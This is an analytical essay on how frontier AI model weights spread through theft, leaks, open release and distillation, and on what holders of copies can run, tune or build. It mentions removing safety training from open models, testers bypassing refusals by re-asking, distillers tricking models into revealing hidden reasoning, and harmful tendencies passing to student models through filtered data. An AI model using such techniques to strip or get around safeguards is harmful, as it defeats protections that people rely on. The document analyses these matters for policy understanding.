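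Some well-known leaks from AI companies involve no weights. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had accidentally published around 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, days after exposing a draft announcement of an unreleased model. The company blamed a packaging mistake. The code let competitors study how the tool worked but did not let anyone run Anthropic's models.

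The public record of leaks is probably much more complete than the record of thefts, because a leaker who posts a model online wants people to find it, and users quickly work out where it came from. A leak to one private buyer would be as hard to detect as a theft. Few public leaks of language-model weights from major developers have been confirmed in three and a half years, and the two best-known, Meta's and Mistral's, both happened after the developer had shared copies with outsiders.

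### Release

Most people who have the weights of a capable model got them because its developer published them. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, including Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, and DeepSeek, which became widely known for a model it published in January 2025. In Europe, Mistral also publishes open-weight models. Moonshot says Kimi K3 still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed frontier models on particular tasks, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

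American companies have shifted in both directions on releasing weights. OpenAI published no language-model weights between GPT-2 in 2019 and August 2025, when it released two fairly small models called gpt-oss. Two days later it launched GPT-5, which was much more capable, and kept its weights private. Meta had been the leading American publisher of weights, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed. In China, Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models but kept its largest, Qwen3-Max, closed when it launched in September 2025.

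These decisions are commercial, and a company can reverse them for its next model. Publishing makes sense for a developer that is behind and wants users, or one that earns its money elsewhere. A company with the best model has more to lose by giving it away. A forecaster who expects releases to keep adding holders is therefore assuming that some company close to the frontier will always find it worthwhile to publish. That may be true, but the fact that weights are easy to copy doesn't guarantee it.

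Governments could also stop releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 had startled Silicon Valley by approaching the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. In July 2026 the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies that it accused of training on American models' outputs.

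Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. They argue that startups and universities can build on a published model without paying to train one, that customers avoid dependence on a single supplier, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. They add that closed models "can be breached", so secrecy does not guarantee safety. They ask policymakers to keep "the frontier plural" by avoiding early restrictions.

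The signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run downloaded models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. Their argument about competition extends beyond model development, because many companies can compete to host, tune or build products on a published model even if only one could afford to train it.

Amodei's reply in the July post is the best-known dissent. He denied that Anthropic wanted a ban and agreed with the signatories about access and customer control, and partly about competition. He rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years. He wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently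 capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from restrictions on open ones, though the tests he proposes would also apply to its own models.

Amodei and the signatories both treat the effect on attackers and defenders as the main safety question, and neither has much evidence on it. Amodei acknowledges this when he asks for testing to settle the matter. He also argues that the model he fears most might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Such a model would add one developer to the world's total but no copies that outsiders could find.

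*DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, focuses more on release. It warns that Chinese companies' habit of publishing weights could give terrorists and other non-state groups dangerous capabilities. It favors limiting China's chip supply over punishing particular companies. It cites leaked remarks by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. If he is right, most of the strong models that anyone can download come from a few companies that are short of chips, and tighter limits on chips would reduce the number of new models available to copy.

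### Why nobody can recall a release

A company that runs a closed model can change it overnight, refuse certain requests or close a customer's account, as Anthropic has done to users it suspected of misuse. The developer loses these powers once people have the weights on their own machines, because the model runs without contacting the company. It also has no complete list of who has a copy. Removing the original download page stops new downloads only from that page, and anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere. A licence can restrict what holders do, but the developer has to find them before it can enforce the licence.

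In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2, realised that they had skipped a required test for toxic output, and took it down within hours. Users had already downloaded it and soon uploaded their own copies.

People who hold a model's weights can also remove its safety training. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", the usual term for models altered this way. The developer can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to switch to it. The signatories of the July letter acknowledge that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Amodei makes the same point, so the two sides agree that a release can't be undone but disagree about whether the risk is worth taking.

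Owners of physical weapons depend much more on the maker. After Turkey bought a Russian air-defence system, the United States expelled it from the F-35 programme in 2019 and kept the aircraft that Lockheed Martin had built for Turkey. An air force that already has F-35s still needs American parts and software to keep them flying. Someone with a model's weights can keep running the model without the developer's help, though it will gradually fall behind newer ones.

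### How many copies, and how old

Hugging Face's download counts give a rough idea of how many copies come from releases. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025), a listing of four versions of the model last updated in November 2025, shows about 342,000 downloads in total. The site's counts normally cover the previous month. They overstate the number of holders, because one user's automated systems may download the same model many times and some requests load only a small part of it, but they also miss copies that people share elsewhere. Even if only one download in a hundred produced a new holder, this one family of models would have gained more than 3,000 holders in a month.

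Many users of open-weight models never have the weights. Notion, a maker of workplace software, told customers after the October breaches that it had been using Fireworks to run such models inside its product. The models were stored on another company's computers, so neither Notion nor its customers needed a copy. Open-weight models therefore have far fewer holders than users, but still many more holders than leaks or known thefts have directly produced.

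The Llama leak is the exception, since the weights spread widely and nobody counted the copies. But Meta soon published better models that anyone can now download legally, so release has almost certainly created more copies than theft and leaks combined. Even a few dozen secret thefts by governments would barely change that total, although one theft of the world's best model could matter more than thousands of downloads of a weaker one.

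Models range from brand new to about a year old when copies spread. The table includes examples of each route. Grok, the model family of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a case of delayed release.

| Model | How copies spread | Launched | Weights spread | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model | Theft | October 2022 | October 2022 | Days |
| LLaMA | Leak | February 2023 | March 2023 | About a week |
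| Mistral's 70-billion-weight model | Leak | September 2023 (end of first training) | January 2024 | Four months |
| Grok-1 | Release | November 2023 | March 2024 | Four months |
| Grok 2.5 | Release | August 2024 | August 2025 | One year |
| Kimi K2 | Release | July 2025 | July 2025 | None |

These ages run from each developer's own launch, so they understate how far the copied models were behind the world's best. Kimi K2 was new when Moonshot published it, but in Moonshot's own comparison it scored 65.8 per cent in a single attempt on a standard test of fixing software bugs, against 72.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had launched two months earlier. xAI published Grok 2.5 only after it had a newer model to sell.

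Developers that are behind tend to publish their best models immediately, while those nearer the front publish older or smaller ones. Premise 3, that people copy frontier weights or will do so, is well supported for models somewhat behind the leaders, but for the best models it depends mostly on thefts that may have gone unreported.

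## Whether training on another model's outputs makes a copy

A company that doesn't have a closed model's weights can still send the model questions and train its own model on the answers. AI researchers call this distillation, with the closed model as the teacher and the company's model as the student. In 2026 American companies and government agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale, and news reports often described the results as copies. If they are copies, distillation is another way for frontier models to spread, alongside theft, leaks and release.

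### How a student model learns

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. A distiller starts with its own model, the student. It sends prompts to another model, the teacher, stores the replies, and trains the student to predict each token of a reply from the prompt and the tokens before it.

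At a given point in a reply, the teacher gives token y the probability p_T(y) and the student gives it p_S(y). Training lowers the average of −log p_S(y) over the tokens the teacher actually chose. Over many samples, that average approaches H(p_T) + KL(p_T‖p_S). The first term depends only on the teacher, so training can reduce only the second, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero only when they match. Training on the teacher's text alone therefore moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities, but only on the prompts that the distiller sent.

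The original distillation technique, from 2015, was more efficient than training on a teacher's replies because the student trained directly on the teacher's probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models do not reveal enough to do this. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 70 per cent and another 20 per cent, a paying customer sees only one word and would need dozens of replies to estimate both figures. Lambert thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for what companies now do.

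The teacher can help without being imitated. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four methods. A distiller can ask the teacher to write new training examples, or trick it into revealing the step-by-step reasoning that many companies hide. It can also use the teacher to remove errors and duplicates from data it already has, or to grade the student's attempts at hard problems. A student trained on those grades learns from its own answers, and the teacher only identifies the good ones.

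In an experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model with three billion weights, on worked solutions from three commercial models. Before this training, the model got 0.76 per cent right on a test of school arithmetic problems. Training on questions and final answers alone raised its score to 3.43 per cent, while training on worked solutions raised it to 51.75 per cent with Gemini's, 53.57 with Claude's and 54.78 with GPT's. On a harder mathematics test, the best score after training on worked solutions was 16.33 per cent, against 11.25 per cent after training on questions and final answers. The initial score below one per cent probably means that the model was not setting out its answers properly, so some of the gain may come from learning how to lay out a solution. The three versions trained on worked solutions also scored nearly the same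 on the easier test, which would be odd if each commercial model had passed on a copy of itself.

Someone who steals the weights gets the teacher's behaviour on every prompt, while a distiller gets an approximation on the topics it paid to query. The distiller also needs its own model, chips and engineers to make use of the replies. CNAS stresses that distillation has a great advantage for the distiller because defences built to protect weights do nothing to stop it.

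### The accusations of 2026

DeepSeek's R1 model raised the issue in January 2025, when it seemed to match OpenAI's best reasoning model at a small fraction of the cost. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation. According to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a U.S. House committee concluded later that year that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation.

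Anthropic published the first detailed numbers on 23 February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says it used internet addresses, payment details and other account data to trace the traffic, in some cases to individual researchers. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch.

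OpenAI and Google made similar complaints the same month. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Congress DeepSeek employees had written code to get around OpenAI's access restrictions and collect its models' outputs. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's hidden reasoning.

On 23 April, the White House took up the accusation in a memorandum to federal agencies, listed as NSTM-4 in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, blamed foreign entities "principally based in China" for "industrial-scale" campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

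The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA went further on 8 September, issuing a joint advisory that named six companies. They wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists the allegations against each company.

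| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported in February | What the agencies alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Extraction of reasoning steps and reinforcement-learning data |
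| Alibaba | Not named | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
| StepFun | Not named | Extraction of reasoning and coding ability in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Not named | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies also said DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million left out what it spent on data from distillation. They thought the campaigns had gone on "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than that Beijing ordered them. They acknowledged that AI companies commonly distil models for legitimate reasons.

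In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. Their third finding is that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The chairmen write in their foreword that major Chinese developers harvested outputs through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. They also criticised American data-labelling firms for selling training data to Chinese developers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The committees drew on the September advisory, among other sources, so their finding is only partly independent of it.

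The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander" in April, PC Gamer reported. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the agencies' advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, and *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reported that four had not immediately replied to questions about the House investigation. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since admitting to distilling Claude would mean admitting a breach of Anthropic's terms, and denying it would invite more questions.

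The accusers also have an interest in the matter. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and argues in the same post that its findings strengthen the case for restricting chip sales to China. Still, the three American developers describe similar methods, and the accused could easily challenge the details about accounts and timing if they were wrong. The evidence that large-scale distillation took place is fairly good, but how much it helped is much less certain.

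### How much distillation contributed

Lambert made an independent estimate the day Anthropic published its figures. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, for a total of 150 billion to 400 billion, nearly all collected by Moonshot and MiniMax. His own team used about 20 billion tokens of such examples to tune its Olmo 3 model. He concluded that the data could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but he would not call it a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' abilities. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were negligible.

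CNAS uses Lambert's estimate to argue the opposite, saying that even a third of the total would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the data used for the equivalent stage of DeepSeek's R1. The research group Epoch AI estimated that data at 6.4 billion tokens, so a third of the total would actually be eight to 21 times as much. At Lambert's rates, DeepSeek's own exchanges come to 1.5 billion to 3.75 billion tokens, less than R1's dataset. That is too much to dismiss entirely, but it is far from showing that DeepSeek depended on Claude. Lambert's estimates cover only the traffic that Anthropic caught, and the companies may have used other American models more.

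Lambert gives two further reasons to doubt that training on more outputs produces a more capable model. Researchers have found that adding a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes a student worse, so a company has to work out how to use them. The best models also now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The student has to generate these attempts itself, which takes most of the computing power. A teacher can still grade them, as Anthropic says Claude did for DeepSeek, but the distiller has to do the rest of the computing itself.

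CNAS replies that well-run firms in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to keep paying for something that did not work. It also quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". This is good evidence that the companies find distillation useful, though it may not be essential. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told Congress in April that distillation does "not fully explain" the companies' progress and can improve a model only to a limited extent. He pointed to their published research, which American scientists recognise as original.

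A proper test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS concedes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the matter either. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, and never by less than four. Companies would show such a lag if they had to wait for each new American model before learning from it, but also if they had less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.AI) combined.

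The April memorandum is in some tension with the September advisory. Kratsios wrote that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Defense One (2026), although they appear to perform comparably on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that he also called them "fragile foundations" for a foreign AI industry. Both documents can be right, because a company could rely heavily on a method that leaves it somewhat behind. But the memorandum doesn't support the idea that distillation makes copies, since a stolen weight file performs exactly as well as the original and, by the White House's own account, a distilled model does not.

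Some Chinese models have also outperformed their supposed teachers at some tasks. Noah Lebovic argued a day after the memorandum, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026), that the White House's claim was out of date, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. In July the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 12 of 35 tests on which Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5. Moonshot chose and published those tests, so the count probably overstates how well K3 compares. The House committees' chairmen report a similar result from a less friendly source, an American developer, which found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

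A student model that surpasses its teacher must have learned something elsewhere, perhaps from its own reinforcement learning or from other teachers. CyberScoop reports that the agencies say Moonshot distilled 18 American models. Even if each of them contributed a lot to Kimi K3, it could not be a copy of all 18.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that might refer to owls, then trained a student model on what was left. The student began to favour owls too. In other runs, a tendency to give harmful answers passed to the student in the same way.

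The effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base model, the model produced by the first large training run, before later tuning. It did not appear when Cloud and colleagues paired models from different bases. They gave a mathematical explanation, which can be simplified as follows. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀, and tuning moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. Let J be the matrix showing how the model's outputs on some prompt respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step of size η, chosen to shrink the squared difference, moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative because η is positive and ‖JΔ‖² is a square.

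The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst neither towards nor away from it, even if the prompt only asks for numbers. Because the same weights also determine what the model says about animals, the student picks up some of the teacher's animal preferences. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different J, and nothing would guarantee any overlap.

Abilities can also pass this way, though only in part. In an experiment reported in *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher model to count letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy, then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points, and in a second version by 32.5 points, to 59.8 per cent. A student from a different family, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent, no better than its 9.8 per cent before training.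 *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found almost no transfer of a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between the OLMo and Qwen families in either direction.

Later experiments weakened the rule about shared bases. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small research models that differed in controlled ways, such as their random starting weights or the order of their training data. They counted the runs in which a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. The comparison students had trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

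| Teacher and student | Runs where the student beat every comparison student | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The teacher and student therefore don't need to share a base model, but sharing one makes the effect much larger and more reliable. Part of the signal in these small models was simply how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, students of three Pythia models kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect, while students of OLMo models kept 5 to 36 per cent.

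The main Pythia models have 160 million weights and Kimi K2 has about six thousand times as many, so the exact figures may not carry over to frontier models. It is also unclear how much of a preference the student picks up. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with owl-loving teachers cannot show whether the student comes to like owls or just picks up the idea of them.

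These results suggest that little of Claude's character would pass to the Chinese companies' models through unrelated text, because the companies trained their own base models. Traits that show in the text may still transfer. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering. Distillers also collect prose, along with code, rather than lists of numbers. They can choose which outputs to leave out, and Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards. A stolen copy of Claude would refuse dangerous requests until somebody removed the refusals, whereas a student model learns to refuse only if its makers train it to.

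### Separate models with a debt

A distilled model is a copy only in the loose sense that its answers resemble another model's. Its maker does not have the other model's weights and so cannot run it. Even if Moonshot's critics are right about all of its exchanges with Claude, Moonshot still had to train Kimi's weights itself.

The word "descendant" fits when the student starts from the teacher's own weights, or when both come from one base model. That shared origin makes them related even if the student never trains on the teacher's outputs, and the subliminal-learning results are a sign of that relationship.

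Most of the disputed Chinese models are better described as separate models that learned, to varying degrees, from the outputs of others. The American company Thinking Machines used another model's outputs openly and to a modest degree. It trained its Inkling model from scratch and then, according to Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin the tuning. If Moonshot did train its Kimi models on Claude's outputs, Claude may also have influenced Inkling indirectly. A family tree cannot show this well, because a model has one original training run but can learn from any number of other models.

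For a forecaster, distillation is closer to the theft of algorithmic insights than to the theft of weights, because it can turn a newcomer into another developer. But that developer may remain a follower, since it needs a stronger model to learn from and that model's owner can withdraw access. Lambert expects companies that consider distillation an extreme risk to offer their best models only inside their own products, though he doubts that any leading developer will soon stop selling direct access.

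## What the holder of copied weights can do with them

Premise 4 of the objection from copying is that whoever gets a copy of a frontier model adds one to the number of leaders. If "leader" means an organisation at the frontier of what AI can do, the premise depends on what the new holder can do with the model. Running it takes the least hardware and skill, adapting it by further training takes more, and producing its successor takes by far the most.

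### Running one copy, and 30,000 agents

To run a model at a useful speed, a holder has to load its weights into the fast memory of AI chips. Kimi K2's trillion weights take up about one terabyte. Nvidia's B300, a leading AI chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so one running copy needs at least four of them. On the older H100, with 80 gigabytes, the model needs 13. Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chip has the same amount of memory as the B300 but reads it more than twice as fast. If the holder stores each weight in half a byte instead of one, the model fits on two B300s, though its answers usually get slightly worse.

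Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, a design called mixture of experts. One DeepSeek model, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time (Grogan 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*). The design greatly reduces the arithmetic but saves no memory, because the next token may need different weights.

A frontier company runs its models on a much larger scale. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. If every agent needed its own copy of a trillion-weight model, the 30,000 agents would take 120,000 B300s.

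Many agents can share one copy of the weights. Each agent needs only its own working memory, which holds intermediate results for every token the agent has read or written. Kimi K2's published design has 61 layers, each storing 576 two-byte numbers per token, for a total of about 70 kilobytes per token. An agent with 100,000 tokens of context therefore needs about seven gigabytes.

A server can hold (S − W)/k agents, where S is the server's memory, W is the memory that the weights take up and k is the working memory of one agent. A server with eight B300 chips has about 2,300 gigabytes of memory. Loading the weights leaves 1,300, enough for about 185 agents, so 30,000 agents need 163 servers, or about 1,300 chips.

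That figure is a minimum. To add one token to every agent's work, the server may have to read almost its entire memory. Its eight chips can read 64 terabytes a second at best, so each round takes about 36 milliseconds and each agent gets at most 28 tokens a second. Real systems are slower, and agents spend much of their time reading long files. Anthropic also doesn't publish the size of its models, which may have well over a trillion weights. A holder might need several thousand chips to match Anthropic's 30,000 agents, but probably not 120,000.

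If an eight-chip server costs about half a million dollars, the minimum of 163 servers would cost about $80 million. Even several times that many would cost less than most estimates of the cost of training a frontier model in 2026. Running a stolen model at this scale is therefore much easier for a government or a large company than training one. A hobbyist could download the same file but could not come close to affording the servers.

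### Why heavy use makes stolen weights less valuable

AI companies used to improve their models mainly by training them on more data with more computing power. Since OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, they have also improved answers by letting the model work longer on each question, which takes more inference compute (the computing power used to run a model). In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers a case where the computing power used in training stays at the level of GPT-4 while the amount used for each answer grows a hundredfold. Someone who stole the weights would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord says was falling about fourfold a year, and would still have to pay for the computing power behind each answer.

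Ord's appendix gives a formula for the total computation a model uses over its life. Leaving out the later stages of training, it is roughly ND + dNI, where N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of questions people ask and I the number of tokens in each answer. A thief avoids the computation for training, ND, but still needs dNI to answer questions. Theft therefore saves D/(D + dI) of the total, since N cancels out.

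For models like GPT-4, Ord suggests that D is about 10 trillion and I about 1,000. With 10 billion questions, the training and inference terms are equal, so stealing the weights saves half the total. If answers become a hundred times longer and the number of questions stays the same, theft saves only about 1 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how many questions the thief wants to ask. A spy agency that asks a million questions saves 99 per cent, even with the longer answers. Ord's claim is about thieves who want to use a model on anything like the scale of a leading company, and it is convincing for them. It applies much less to a government that wants help with a few thousand hard problems.

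Hackers can do a lot with little inference compute. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which models tried to break into simulated company networks. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's Claude models, $46 with Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

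Ord's assumption about training has held only in part. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about three times as much computing power to train as GPT-4, and xAI's Grok 4 about 24 times as much, though Epoch AI labels its figures for both newer models speculative. The training cost a thief avoids has therefore risen at some companies.

A company can also use inference during training, which Ord treats separately. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search looked many moves ahead to find better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search selected, and repeated the process. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, the final network scored 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185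 with it, far above any human.

A thief who took only AlphaGo Zero's weights would have had a professional-level player that needed very little computing power, because training had already built much of the benefit of DeepMind's searches into the weights. To get the superhuman player, the thief would have had to supply the computing power to search at every move. The more of its inference compute a company uses for training, the more valuable its weights are to a thief. Reinforcement learning, which the best language models now depend on, uses inference compute this way.

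Two holders of the same weights can get answers of different quality if one can run more inference. By Ord's rough rule, a tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in training (10 to the power 0.7). A holder who can afford only a hundredth of the leader's inference on each question would therefore get answers as if the model had been trained with about a twenty-fifth of the computing power. It could make up the difference on a few questions by running much more inference on them, up to the point where more stops helping. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate inference, the extra computing for a single task sometimes costs as much as a small training run.

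### Studying and tuning a copy

A holder needs only one running copy to study a model and adapt it, and no company can cut off its access. The holder can also read the probabilities that companies hide from paying customers, so it can use the original, more efficient form of distillation.

Adapting a large model is also much cheaper than training one. In low-rank adaptation, a common method, the holder keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a block of weights with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, or 64 million numbers, the correction can be the product of two narrow blocks, one 8,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,000. Training changes only the 256,000 numbers in these two blocks, 0.4 per cent as many as in the original. This is often enough to teach a model a specialised task or a new style, though it seldom turns a weak model into a strong one.

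Removing safeguards is easier still, though AISI hardly needed to in its own tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly ones that involved reverse-engineering software, and the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

Grogan argues that holding a model's weights gives a government control that no contract can provide. He wrote in March 2026, soon after the American government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded it from government contracts. A government that holds the weights doesn't depend on a supplier's usage policy, finances or staff. Grogan is right about control, but the model may be a year out of date.

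He also thinks later training now matters more than the first large run. He points to GPT-5, which used less computing power in that first run than GPT-4.5 but ended up better because OpenAI did more training afterwards. If this is generally true, the holder of a strong base model could improve it a lot without repeating the most expensive step.

Some of Grogan's broader claims are too strong, including that open models have reached the frontier and that inference costs are approaching zero. Two months later, Epoch AI still found a gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Later training also needs a great deal of inference.

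### Producing a successor

A copy can help its holder build the next model, mainly by doing research. In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open-ended AI safety problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents spent a total of 800 hours proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings, for roughly $18,000. They closed 97 per cent of the performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. Nine agents would fit easily on one eight-chip server. But Anthropic chose the problem, and it had a measurable score, which many research questions lack.

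Gains across a whole company are harder to measure. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used several models to estimate the effect on research output. One uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard economic formula. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, their output under this formula is proportional to the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the output. Output more than doubles in all of METR's models, assuming each line of code is as useful as before. If AI makes code longer or worse, the gain is smaller.

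AI progress speeds up by much less than researchers do. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. It disputes an estimate from Anthropic that seems to imply they would have to work about 40 times as fast. If progress grows as a fixed power of research speed, making researchers 2.8 times as fast would make progress about 1.6 times as fast on Redwood's figure and 1.2 times as fast on Anthropic's. Both figures are guesses.

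Researchers also need computing power to test ideas and train models. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that compute limits progress and may become a more important constraint as other constraints ease. A copy would give its holder AI assistants that can work around the clock, but no extra chips for running experiments. The company that trained the original has the same assistants and usually far more chips. The copy can remove one of the leader's advantages, but the holder would need advantages of its own to catch up.

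The assistants also need direction. Mint reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. A thief would have to provide the supervisors, and those who copied bombs and bombers often lacked experienced people.

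Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Success rates rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later. But leading companies don't publish the code and data behind their best models, so a stolen copy could not simply rerun its own training. Amodei forecasts three or four companies, with the exception that AI models might one day make new models themselves. For that exception to apply to a stolen copy, it would have to manage without supervisors and without the unpublished code and data.

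### How copies age

Copied weights stay the same while the leading developer trains new models. Studies of open-weight models give the best measure of how quickly a copy falls behind, because anyone can compare a published model with earlier closed models.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, its Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar gap using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a closed model first reached an open model's score.

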